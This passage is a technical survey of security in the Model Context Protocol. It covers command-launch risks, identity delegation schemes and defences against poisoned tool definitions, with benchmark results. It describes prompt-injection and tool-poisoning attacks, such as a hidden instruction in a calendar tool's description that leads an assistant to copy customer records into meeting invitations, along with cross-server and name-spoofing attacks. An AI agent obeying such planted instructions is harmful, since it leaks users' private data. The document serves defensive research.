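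LangChain and Anthropic both told OX that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic did not consider it a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic also considered stdio's way of running commands a secure default and left developers to check the input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. OX is the source for Anthropic's replies.

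#### Who controls the launch configuration

Which position is right for a given deployment depends on whether the person who writes the command is already allowed to run programs on that machine.

| Who supplies the command | Where it runs | Does it cross a security boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's owner | The owner's computer | No, the owner can run any program anyway |
| An agent that edits the owner's configuration file | The owner's computer | Yes, if outside text prompted the edit and the owner did not knowingly approve it |
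| A stranger whose instructions the owner copies | The owner's computer | Yes, in effect, if the owner does not understand the command |
| A customer of an online service | The service's computer | Yes, the customer gains the service's own access |

Anthropic's reply applies to the first case and partly to the second. Its mention of a "file change" suggests a desktop application in which the agent proposes a new configuration and the user decides whether to accept it. This protects the user only if the approval step shows the full command and the user reads it.

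The reply fails for the online service, where the attacker is the one who gives permission and the company that owns the machine is never asked. A successful attacker could read whatever the service's process can read, including API keys, databases and other customers' conversations. GPT Researcher has this problem whenever someone runs it as a service for people who shouldn't control the machine.

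This doesn't show that the protocol itself is broken. The stdio launch function is meant to start programs, and a developer who connects it to a public web form has exposed it to strangers. OX emphasizes that the command runs even if no MCP server starts. But unless someone has approved the program beforehand, the client can only find out whether it is an MCP server by running it.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the four changes that OX proposed:

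- Clients would launch servers only from a manifest, a fixed description of the program, and no longer from an arbitrary command.
- The development kits would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using launch arguments that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

Blocking dangerous programs would achieve the least. Developers commonly write MCP servers in Python or JavaScript, so the kits would have to permit the programs that run those languages, and these can also run an attacker's code. The dangerous-mode switch seems more useful because it would not affect fixed local configurations and would warn the developers most likely to make GPT Researcher's mistake. OX is right that a safer default in the official kits would reach far more projects than a warning in a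 policy document. Anthropic declined to modify the protocol.

#### Estimated exposure and confirmed results

OX estimates that the problem affects more than 200 open-source projects with 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. These figures indicate how widely the code is used, but not how many applications let an outsider choose the launch command, which is what makes the behaviour dangerous. A developer who downloads the kit to write a calendar server adds to the download count without creating this risk. Because the client does the launching, a publicly accessible server is at risk only if its software also starts other servers on request.

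OX's confirmed findings are far fewer, but still serious. In tests, its researchers ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. They also made more than 30 private disclosures, which led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical and to patches in individual projects. These results show that several developers had exposed the launch function to people who should not control it. Neither ITPro nor Infosecurity Magazine reported a criminal attack in its coverage.

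## Gateways and delegation chains for joining split identities

When Mira's assistant called three servers for one request, no single party had a record of the whole chain. If she leaves the company, someone has to withdraw her access in several places. Engineers have proposed three ways to rejoin split identities. A company can let its identity provider, the system behind its employees' single login, decide who may connect to which server. The company can also send every call through a gateway that supplies the right credential for each server. Or the request can carry a signed record of who passed authority to whom.

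### One policy at the identity provider

Employees often log in to two applications through the same identity provider and then connect one to the other with OAuth. IETF's *ID Token Authz Grant* (2025), a draft internet standard, points out that the identity provider can't see this connection. The company therefore can't block it centrally, and an employee can link a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

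MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA) makes the identity provider part of the process. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, declared this optional extension stable on 18 June 2026. Applied to Mira's calendar, the flow in Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* runs as follows:

1. Mira logs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider. The client keeps the identity token from this login.
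2. The client sends that token to the identity provider and asks for a grant for the calendar server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether Mira's group may use this server. If not, it refuses, and the client never gets a token for the server.
4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), a signed statement of who Mira is and what she may reach.
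5. The client presents the ID-JAG to the calendar's authorization server, which checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It matches Mira to an account and issues an ordinary access token.
6. The client calls the calendar server with that token.

Mira sees no consent page for the calendar. This also prevents most of the attacks on remote logins, because they began with a link to an authorization server's login page and an EMA client must not send the user there. A server that keeps its ordinary login open for other customers is still exposed to them.

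Revoking access at the identity provider blocks new grants immediately, but tokens already issued may keep working, even though the documentation promises immediate effect across all clients. EMA builds on OAuth token exchange. *RFC 8693*, the standard for token exchange by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, so whether a revocation carries over depends on the implementation. Unless the calendar's authorization server is also notified that Mira has left, her access token may work until it expires.

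EMA controls connections, and the identity provider is not involved in the tool calls that follow. EMA also does not control the personal access token in Mira's configuration file or the service key that the customer-database server uses behind its own login.

The identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorization server must all support the extension. The Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first identity provider, Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies with servers, including Asana and Figma. Okta (2026) described its own support as a beta programme at the time. WorkOS later added Datadog, Notion and Slack to the list of servers. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has planned a public test of whether products from different vendors work together, and EMA is one of the protocols it will cover. So far the evidence is mostly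 lists of adopters, which show that supporting products exist but not how reliably they work together.

### A gateway that translates credentials

Many servers don't support EMA, and some of the services behind them don't support OAuth. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company whose teams had built dozens of MCP servers. Some had no authentication, some used one API key for all callers, and a few used full OAuth. The company put a single gateway in front of them.

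In the paper's example, two callers share one server for Microsoft's office software, because building a server for each would double the work. An employee asks an assistant to summarise unread mail, and that call must reach only the employee's own mailbox. An automated job compiles a team calendar every night and must not be able to act as any employee.

The design classifies each call by persona (whether a person is present or an automated job is running) and by the credential that the service behind the server accepts.

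| Credential for the service behind the server | Person using an assistant | Automated job |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| API key, either fixed or generated for the caller | Yes | Yes |
| OAuth login in a browser, with PKCE | Yes | No |
| OAuth client credentials, with which a program logs in as itself | No | Yes |
| A platform's own identity for applications | No | Yes |

Kumar and colleagues call the persona axis a security boundary because a job that can't obtain a token through a user's login can't impersonate that user. The boundary is weaker in the API-key row, where the service receives the same fixed key from both callers and can't tell them apart. The separation then depends on the gateway's own checks.

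#### One call through the gateway

Suppose Mira's employer puts the customer-database server behind such a gateway. The database accepts only a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person.

1. Mira logs in through her employer's single login. The gateway stores her token and gives her assistant a session handle, a string with no readable content.
2. The assistant calls the lookup tool and sends the handle.
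3. The gateway finds Mira's token from the handle and renews it if it has expired.
4. It checks whether Mira may act through the database's service account.
5. If she may, the gateway attaches the service account's credential, forwards the call, and logs both identities.

Without step 4, anyone who could reach the tool would gain the service account's full privileges, and the gateway would be a confused deputy. The database's log still shows only the service account, so the record that names Mira exists only at the gateway.

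If the service behind the server accepts OAuth, the gateway uses a token in Mira's name and the service applies her permissions. For the nightly job, the gateway attaches a key that an administrator configured in advance. In each case the gateway controls whether a caller may use a tool, and the service controls which data the credential can access.

The session handle is itself a credential, since a thief who copies it could use Mira's session. The gateway logs in automated jobs by having them submit an account's password directly, a method that OAuth 2.1 drops. MCP's authorization rules require OAuth 2.1, so a company copying the design should choose another method, such as client credentials. The paper's claim that MCP has no binding authorization rules is out of date. A server that implements the rules must, for instance, check each token's audience.

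#### Evidence from the deployment

Kumar and colleagues report that the gateway runs in production in front of dozens of servers. They say that a single query of its log showed what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, and that persuading teams to give up their own logins was harder than the cryptography. These are their own claims, and they give no numbers of users, calls, errors or prevented attacks. They don't name the company, although two of the three authors list PayPal email addresses.

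A company could also use a gateway for its own servers and EMA for servers that other companies run. The Agentic AI Foundation describes EMA as a way for an agent to reach a server outside its company's identity system.

### Impersonation and delegation in token exchange

MCP forbids a server to forward the token it received, so the server needs a different token for the service behind it. Token exchange is a standard way to get one. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a front-end server receives a user's access token. It sends that token to the authorization server, along with its own credentials and the address of the service it wants to call. The authorization server checks the token and the credentials, then returns a new token for that service, valid for one minute.

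The authorization server asks for the server's own credentials because otherwise anyone who stole an access token could trade it for further tokens.

The new token can represent the caller through impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, it identifies only Mira, so the service can't distinguish her assistant from her. In delegation, it identifies Mira as the subject and the assistant as the actor, usually in a field called `act`. The service can then log that the assistant acted for Mira, which addresses South's complaint that services record an agent's call as if the user had made it.

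To request delegation, a client can send two tokens, one for the person and one for the agent. The authorization server determines whether the token it issues names both. In Kumar and colleagues' gateway, the company's login system adds the agent's name during the exchange. They warn that a common setup mistake is to make the login system expect the gateway's name as the incoming token's audience. The system then rejects valid requests, because that token names the agent's application as its audience until the agent reaches the gateway.

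Different organisations may also record delegation differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April, notes that existing standards do not define one consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to specify each actor's type.

### A chain in which permissions only shrink

The choice of token matters more in a longer chain. Suppose a person asks a coordinating agent for research on climate policy. The coordinating agent gives the task to a specialist agent at another organisation, and the specialist calls a search tool on an MCP server.

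The search server can check that an ordinary access token is valid, was issued for this server and permits searching. The token doesn't have to show that a coordinating agent was involved, what the person originally allowed, or what the task was for. To give a helper narrower permissions, the specialist has to ask an authorization server for another token.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which one token grows as the task moves along. Each party adds a signed block, and nobody can remove or alter the earlier ones. In his version of the research task, the token ends up with these blocks:

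| Block | Signed by | Tools allowed | Spending limit | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | The person's system | Search, email | 500 cents | At most 3 delegations, valid for 30 minutes |
| 1, delegation | The coordinating agent | Search | 100 cents | Purpose: research on climate policy trends |
| 2, completion | The specialist | – | – | Reports 3 cents spent and a fingerprint of the result |

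The specialist sends blocks 0 and 1 with its call, in a separate HTTP header. The search server verifies the signatures and applies the restrictions in every block. If *T*ᵢ is the set of tools allowed in block *i*, the tools allowed after *n* delegations are

*T* = *T*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₙ

Here the intersection is {search, email} ∩ {search} = {search}. Another block can only remove tools from this set, so the specialist can't restore permission to send email. The specialist can give a helper a narrower set of its own permissions without contacting anyone.

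Token exchange can record a chain of actors in the `act` field, and Kumar and colleagues use it that way, so Prakash overstates the case in writing that it leaves no record of the original chain of authorization. AIP differs from OAuth mainly in who signs the chain. In OAuth, an authorization server issues a new token at each step and signs the whole record, whereas in AIP each agent signs its own step, which also works between companies that share no authorization server. Prakash presents AIP as an addition to MCP's OAuth login.

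#### What the chain does not control

The spending limit shrinks along each branch but doesn't cap the total across branches. The coordinating agent could give six specialists 100 cents each, and every token would pass even though the total of 600 cents exceeds the person's limit of 500. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

The completion block is the specialist's own report. Its signature proves who made the report but not that the specialist did the work as described, unless the coordinating agent or an outside party also checks and signs it.

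AIP also depends on finding the right public key for each signer. An established agent publishes its key in a document on its organisation's website and signs the document with the same key. Prakash says this signature exposes a forged document if someone hijacks the site, but only a server that already knew the old key would notice, because the hijacker could put a new key in the document and sign it with that. A short-lived helper agent avoids the problem because its name is its key.

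#### Reported tests and costs

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, a plain signed token without delegation features rejected 400, and unsigned requests were never rejected. The 200 attempts that only AIP stopped broke two AIP rules that a plain token doesn't have, the limit on the number of delegations and the requirement to state a purpose. The purpose rule is easy to satisfy, since the server checks only that the field isn't empty. Repeating the attacks 100 times shows that the programs apply the checks consistently, but not how AIP would fare against an attack its designer had not anticipated.

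The costs are small:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a single-step token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Extra time for a tool call over HTTP, single-step token | 0.22 ms, on top of 0.30 ms |
| Size of each added delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Extra time in a two-agent task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms of 2,749 ms (0.086%) |

The last row is an average of ten runs. All the programs ran on one computer, so the times leave out the delay of fetching another company's key over the internet. Prakash has not deployed AIP in production or compared it with a real OAuth system, so it is unknown whether it would be faster than token exchange.

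### The same problems in A2A, Agora and ANP

Identity problems also arise when agents talk to each other. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with three protocols for communication between agents. In A2A, each agent publishes a card listing its abilities. Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate and share the agreed rules as documents. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents decentralised identifiers, which are names tied to cryptographic keys.

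| Problem | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving identity | No strict check when a tool or agent registers | OAuth and signed tokens | Agents declare their own identity | Cryptographic identifiers |
| Unique names | Not enforced | Not enforced across deployments | Agents name themselves | Guaranteed by the identifiers |
| Permissions that last too long | Tokens rarely expire | No strict limit on token lifetime | Temporary permissions can persist | Tokens can be reused across layers |
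| Withdrawing access after an update | Not enforced | Possible, but not required | Old roles can persist | Application credentials can stay valid |

Of the four protocols, ANP handles names and proof of identity best, but all four have trouble with permissions that outlast their purpose. Strong proof of identity also doesn't show that an agent is honest. Anbiaee and colleagues note that agents in ANP's open discovery declare their own capabilities, so a malicious one can advertise skills it doesn't have.

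These ratings are judgements based on the protocols' designs, not counts of incidents, and some of the MCP ratings look too harsh. MCP's current rules tell authorization servers to issue short-lived tokens. A server also normally receives only the arguments of its own calls, so the claim that agents share their whole context with tools describes a careless host.

#### A payment sent to the wrong server

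The researchers tested one identity problem in MCP by connecting a client to a legitimate payment server and a malicious one that offered a tool with the same name. They ran the same payment task 100 times under each condition.

| How the client chose between the two tools | Calls to the malicious server |
|---|---|
| First in the list, legitimate server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First in the list, malicious server listed first | 100 of 100 |
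| Best match to the task, malicious description contained trust cues | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, identical descriptions, ties broken at random | 52 of 100 |

The results follow almost entirely from the selection rules, and the last is what a coin toss would give, so they don't indicate how often real assistants make this mistake. But they show that a valid login at each server doesn't determine which server should receive a call. Anbiaee and colleagues propose binding each tool's identity to its provider with a cryptographic signature. A company's list of approved servers would block an unknown payment server, but not an approved server that later adds a tool with a copied name.

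### The credentials a gateway collects

The main objection to a gateway is that an attacker who takes it over gains access to everything behind it. Kumar and colleagues' gateway stores users' tokens and the service keys for many servers, and their paper does not examine what would happen if an attacker broke into the gateway.

A flaw at Smithery, a registry that also hosts MCP servers for other developers, shows how this can go wrong. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found it in June 2025. Smithery built each server from files its developer submitted, but one setting could point outside the submitted project, which exposed files on Smithery's build machine. These included a token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran the servers.

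Smithery's build process used that token to reach a store of software images, but the token also gave control over the running machines. GitGuardian could use it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on them. In traffic it recorded to one server, GitGuardian saw an API key that a client had sent. The same method could have exposed the keys of thousands of customers.

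GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so its phrase "compromised thousands of AI servers" describes what an attacker could have done.

A company's internal gateway poses the same danger as Smithery, a hosting service where one credential gave access to thousands of servers. A token with narrower permissions would not have given GitGuardian direct control of the machines. Long-lived customer keys increased the possible damage, because a thief could have kept using them after the fix.

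Leaving credentials where they are is also risky. Trail of Bits describes how long-term API keys end up in insecure configuration files. Suppose a company has 30 servers, each holding one key and each with an independent 2% chance of a break-in over a year. The chance of losing at least one key is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, and the expected loss is 0.6 keys. A gateway that holds all 30 keys and has the same 2% chance of a break-in has the same expected loss, but the company has a 2% chance of losing every key and a 98% chance of losing none.

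On these assumptions, a gateway reduces the expected loss only if it is better protected than the average server. That is plausible when dozens of teams would otherwise each write their own login code. But a company that couldn't survive losing all its keys at once may still prefer to spread them out. It can also run separate gateways for its most sensitive systems, and replace stored keys with short-lived tokens wherever the services accept them.

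The alternatives also concentrate power. Under EMA, clients hold the access tokens, but whoever controls the identity provider could issue grants in any employee's name. In AIP, anyone who steals the signing key of a person's system could start new delegation chains in that person's name. AIP's first version relies on short-lived tokens and has no working way to revoke a stolen key.

### A correctly identified agent can still follow a poisoned description

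Suppose Mira's employer adopts all three approaches, and the calendar server's description contains the hidden instruction to copy customer details into meeting invitations. She asks her assistant to book a call with a customer.

As with OAuth alone, every check passes and the invitation still carries the details out. The identity provider has approved both connections, the gateway confirms that Mira may use the database's service account, and the signed chain shows that she allowed her assistant to read customer records and create events.

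These checks show who passed authority to whom. Whoever wrote the calendar's description passed on no authority, so they don't appear in the chain. AIP's purpose field doesn't help either, because the agent that followed the hidden instruction also fills in that field. Prakash therefore says the token cannot prevent the misuse of permitted tools.

Shrinking permissions can still limit the damage if the work is divided well. If Mira's assistant gave the booking to a specialist that could use only the calendar, and told it only the customer's name and the time, the poisoned description couldn't cause the specialist to leak any other customer details. But the assistant must also keep the calendar's description out of its own context, or the poisoned instruction could influence it before it delegates the booking.

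The gateway's log would also make an investigation easier, since it lists the lookup and the invitation together under Mira's name.

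## Defences against poisoned tool definitions

Defences against poisoned tool definitions check the definition itself, its influence on the model, or the resulting tool call. Each type of check misses different attacks and depends on different people.

| What the defence checks | An attack it stops | An attack it misses | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the definition | A stranger copies a trusted tool's name and description | The real publisher writes a hidden instruction | Publishers, client developers and whoever vouches for the publishers' keys |
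| Whether the definition changed | A server alters a description after approval | The description was malicious from the start | Developers of hosts and clients |
| How the definition influenced the model | A calculator's description redirects an email | The calculator receives stolen data in its own argument | Whoever runs the model |
| What the resulting call may do | Customer records leave in a meeting invitation | The agent cancels a meeting that it is allowed to cancel | Whoever sets the tools' permissions |

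*MCP-DPT* (2026) maps existing defences to the parts of an MCP system and finds that they often cluster around the tools, leaving hosts, transports and the registries that supply servers with less protection. It suggests that developers often put defences where they are easiest to build, even if a defence there lacks the authority or information to prevent an attack. The host has both, since it loads every definition and sends every call. But the maintainers who rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports mostly left the checks to somebody else.

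### Signed definitions and registered identities

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that publishers sign their tool definitions. Each publisher signs with a private key and gives clients the matching public key. The signature covers the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and the client verifies it before the definition reaches the user or the model. An attacker who copies a well-known company's document scanner, including the company's name, can't produce that company's signature, so the client can hide the copy.

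Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean this kind of impersonation, so their claim that ETDI counters it doesn't extend to hidden instructions. A publisher can sign a description that contains them. The scheme also depends on the client having the right key. A client would have rejected the `postmark-mcp` package if it expected Postmark's key, but not if it accepted the key of whoever uploaded the package.

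ETDI can also use OAuth and a policy engine, a separate program that decides whether to allow each tool call. The engine receives the tool's identity, the action, the target and circumstances such as the time or the user's department. It can limit which tools may call one another. These rules could block a harmful call even when the tool's definition has a valid signature.

One detail of ETDI's OAuth design needs to change. The host gives the user's token to the MCP server, which forwards it to the tool. If the tool is a separate service, this is token passthrough, which MCP forbids. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they report no tests against attacks.

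*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that covers users, agents, MCP servers, models and datasets. Each receives a 32-character identity code and a digital credential, and both sides of a connection verify each other. Every call carries a security context, which includes the user the agent acts for, an identifier for the whole chain of calls, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy engine can permit the call, refuse it, or permit it on conditions.

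In one example, a tool for sales figures accepts requests only from certain roles in one organisation. Its rules allow the results to be stored long term, but not in the agent's long-term memory, and the results can't be used to train models. Mira's employer could use similar rules to stop customer records from going to the calendar server. The shared identifier would link the two servers' logs.

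A registered publisher can still write a poisoned description. The agent also assembles the security context for each call, so the policy is reliable only if ordinary software sets the risk level and a model misled by the description can't lower it. Hou and colleagues use examples and a mapping of threats to controls to explain what each part of the design is for, but they don't measure how many attacks the design would stop.

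### Pinning a definition by its hash

A client can detect a change to a tool's definition without knowing who wrote it. When the user approves the tool, the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition's text. It then compares that hash with the hash of each later version. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

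Suppose Mira's calendar server offers a tool called `create_event` with the description "Creates an event in the user's calendar."

1. The client writes out the whole definition in a fixed order, including the description of every argument. Call this text *D*₁.
2. Mira approves the tool, and the client stores *h*₁ = SHA-256(*D*₁).
3. In the next session, the client requests the tool list and hashes the definition before the model sees it. The result is *h*₁ again, so the client loads the tool without asking her.
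4. A month later, the server's operator adds one sentence that instructs the model to copy customer details into invitations. The new text, *D*₂, has the hash *h*₂.
5. Since *h*₂ differs from *h*₁, the client withholds the tool from the model and shows Mira the added sentence.

If the sentence had been there when Mira first approved the tool, the client would have stored *h*₂ and found nothing wrong later:

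| Definition | Stored hash | Hash in a later session | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and unchanged | *h*₁ | *h*₁ | Loads the tool |
| Honest at approval, altered later | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Withholds the tool and asks Mira |
| Malicious at approval, unchanged | *h*₂ | *h*₂ | Loads the tool |

A matching hash shows only that the text is the one Mira approved. Pinning would have detected the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration and the altered bank-details tool in Microsoft's scenario, but not the change to the server's code in `postmark-mcp`.

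To help detect such changes, ETDI lets the publisher include a hash of the interface behind the tool. This helps when an honest publisher changes the interface, but a server can change its behaviour without changing its interface. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading the user's financial documents without changing its version number. If the publisher also leaves the definition and the interface hash unchanged, the client cannot detect the change.

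ETDI's sample code also has a gap in how it handles lower version numbers. When a tool's definition changes, the client asks the user to approve it again unless the version number is lower than before. In that case, the code only logs a warning, with a comment that a policy should decide what happens next, and then stores the new hash as approved. A developer who copied this code without adding the policy would let a dishonest publisher bypass the approval by lowering the version number.

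Pinning also interrupts users when a publisher makes an honest correction. Showing only the changed sentence would make it easier to decide whether to approve the change, though people who see many harmless changes may stop reading them. Pinning is still the easiest of these defences to adopt, because a host's developer can add it without cooperation from publishers, model providers or MCP's maintainers.

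To catch a definition that is malicious from the start, a person or program has to read it before approval. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their attack scenarios. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to audit MCP servers because fixed rules can't recognise every harmful meaning. A poisoned description could also misdirect the auditing model, so their system treats everything it examines as untrusted.

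### What certificates add in AttestMCP

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) claims that MCP's design raises attack success by 23–41% compared with equivalent tools connected without MCP. It also reports that AttestMCP, its proposed extension to MCP, reduces the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 312 from the InjecAgent benchmark and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote 137 specifically for MCP. In the baseline, the agent called the same kinds of tools directly as functions, with the same attack texts and prompting and an added delay to match MCP's.

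| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% | 14.2% |
| Attacks from one server on another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% | 8.7% |
| Sampling, in which a server sends a prompt to the client's model | – | 67.2% | – | – | 11.3% |
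| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% | 12.4% |

The 23–41% range is in percentage points, and it leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points. In relative terms, the overall success rate doubled.

It is less clear that MCP caused the increase. A different connection can change a model's decision only by changing the text the model receives or how the host presents it. Maloyan and Namiot list what they held constant but don't compare the full inputs the model received. They also don't explain what an attack between servers means in the baseline, where the tools are direct function calls. The experiment shows that their MCP setup was more vulnerable than their direct setup, but not which feature of MCP was responsible.

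With one compromised server, the attack success rate rose from 47.8% when it was the only server connected to 78.3% when it was one of five. A system prompt that told the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

#### Separating the certificates from the other changes

AttestMCP combines five measures:

- A certificate states who runs a server and which MCP features it may use.
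- A keyed hash authenticates each message.
- A label marks sampling requests that come from a server.
- The user must authorize any flow of data from one server to another.
- A timestamp and a one-time number prevent an attacker from replaying a message.

Strictly speaking, only the certificate is attestation. The researchers didn't remove the measures one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the fall from 52.8% to 12.4% came from the certificate.

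A separate test shows how much isolation between servers could explain:

| Flow of data between servers | Success of cross-server attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed when the user approves it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

By default, AttestMCP prompts the user to approve flows between servers, which suggests that about 31.7% of cross-server attacks would succeed. The reported rate is 8.7%, the same as when those flows are forbidden. If the researchers tested it with flows forbidden, isolation accounts for the whole improvement against cross-server attacks, and the agent completes only 61.8% of its tasks. If they tested it with user approval, the other four measures together account for at most 23 percentage points of the improvement. The certificate's own contribution is unknown in both cases.

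The overall figures also don't quite match the results for the four attack types. Any mix of those attacks that gives 52.8% under ordinary MCP would give at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, but the overall figure is 12.4%. The discrepancy is small, and the reduction is still large.

A bigger limitation for poisoned definitions is that Maloyan and Namiot placed their attacks in retrieved content, tool responses and sampling requests, not in tool descriptions. A certified server could still offer a poisoned description, and they acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop an authorized server from serving malicious content. Their results also assume that users read authorization prompts carefully.

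The reported median overhead per message is 8.3 milliseconds when the client has to validate a certificate and 2.4 milliseconds when it has already stored the result. Neither figure includes the time a user spends deciding whether to allow a transfer between servers.

### Tracing a call to the text that influenced it

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect when one tool's description has influenced a call to another tool. It uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each piece of earlier text affects the next piece of output.

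When the model writes a tool call, MindGuard works through these steps:

1. It separates the model's context into the user's request, each tool's definition and the results of earlier calls.
2. It combines the attention from the model's layers and removes words that attract attention regardless of their meaning.
3. It measures how strongly each source influenced the choice of tool and the arguments. Squaring the attention weights before adding them keeps many tiny values from looking like one strong influence.
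4. It compares the influence of each tool that the model didn't call with the influence of the sources that should matter.

The last step uses the ratio

α = *w*ₛ / (*w*ᵤ + *w*꜀)

where *w*ₛ is the influence of an uncalled tool, *w*ᵤ that of the user's request and *w*꜀ that of the called tool's own definition. With invented numbers, suppose Mira asks for an email, and her request has an influence of 0.30 and the email tool's definition 0.20. If a calculator's definition has an influence of 0.02, the ratio is 0.04. If its influence is 0.60, the ratio is 1.2. MindGuard flags the call when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold and names the calculator as the source.

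The researchers tested five open models in seven configurations, using poisoned cases from the MCPTox benchmark. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a detector separates attacks from normal calls across all thresholds. Average precision was 94–99% when the normal calls came from contexts without a poisoned tool, and 82–98% when a poisoned description was present but hadn't changed the normal calls. The second, harder test matters because a user could keep a poisoned tool connected for weeks before it affects anything.

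When MindGuard detected an attack, it correctly identified the poisoned tool in 95–100% of cases. The check took less than a second and needed no extra output from the model.

Most developers who use a commercial model can't run MindGuard, because it needs the model's attention weights and they don't have access to them. The model's provider would have to run it, or the developer would have to host an open model. The tested models were fairly small, such as Qwen3-8b and Mistral-7b, so these results don't show how well the method works on the largest commercial models.

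Wang and colleagues also exclude calls to the poisoned tool itself, because they expect ordinary permission systems to catch them. Invariant's addition tool is a counterexample, since Cursor's approval dialog didn't show the stolen SSH key. The ratio also counts only tool definitions as suspicious sources, so it doesn't cover instructions in an email that a tool retrieved.

### Limiting where data may go

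The remaining approach doesn't depend on recognising the poisoned text. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that several permitted calls can combine into an action nobody permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a salary spreadsheet, summarise text and send email without being allowed to email a summary of the salaries.

ChainCaps is a proxy between the MCP client and its servers. It gives every piece of data a budget, the set of places that the data may still reach. When a tool combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

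*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the limit that the tool itself places on its output. Suppose the budgets for Mira's data are as follows:

- The customer's record may appear on her screen or return to the customer database.
- Her free times may appear on her screen or go into a calendar event.

A summary of both may appear only on her screen, because that is the only destination both budgets allow. If the calendar's poisoned description makes the model put the summary into an invitation, the proxy blocks the call without having to determine why the model made it.

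Like ChainCaps, Prakash's delegation chains only remove permissions, but they restrict an agent rather than the data. It follows from ChainCaps's budget formula that if the proxy allows data to reach a destination without a special release, that destination was in the original budget of every source that contributed to the data, because an intersection can't add a destination that one of its inputs lacked.

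The proxy can't tell which parts of the context the model used to write an argument, so it applies the combined limits of everything the model has read. Once Mira's assistant has read the full customer record, the proxy would also block a harmless invitation that contains only the customer's name. Her employer could avoid this with a separate lookup tool that returns just the name and email address, and whose limits allow them to be used in invitations. Otherwise, the call needs a single-use signed token that releases that specific data for that call.

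*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a coarser rule that allows, denies or audits each pair of tools an agent uses in sequence. This rule would be easier to write, but a ban on calendar events after database lookups would apply even when the lookup returned nothing confidential. Before each call, the framework also checks a signed permission that limits the tool, its arguments, the type of operation and the time.

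#### Results on 82 tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs for each model. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached an action outside its budget or helped to authorize one.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
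| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved instructions in retrieved content, scripts that the agent wrote to be run later, and data passed between programs in a command shell. In the last two cases, the data moves where the proxy can't fully inspect it.

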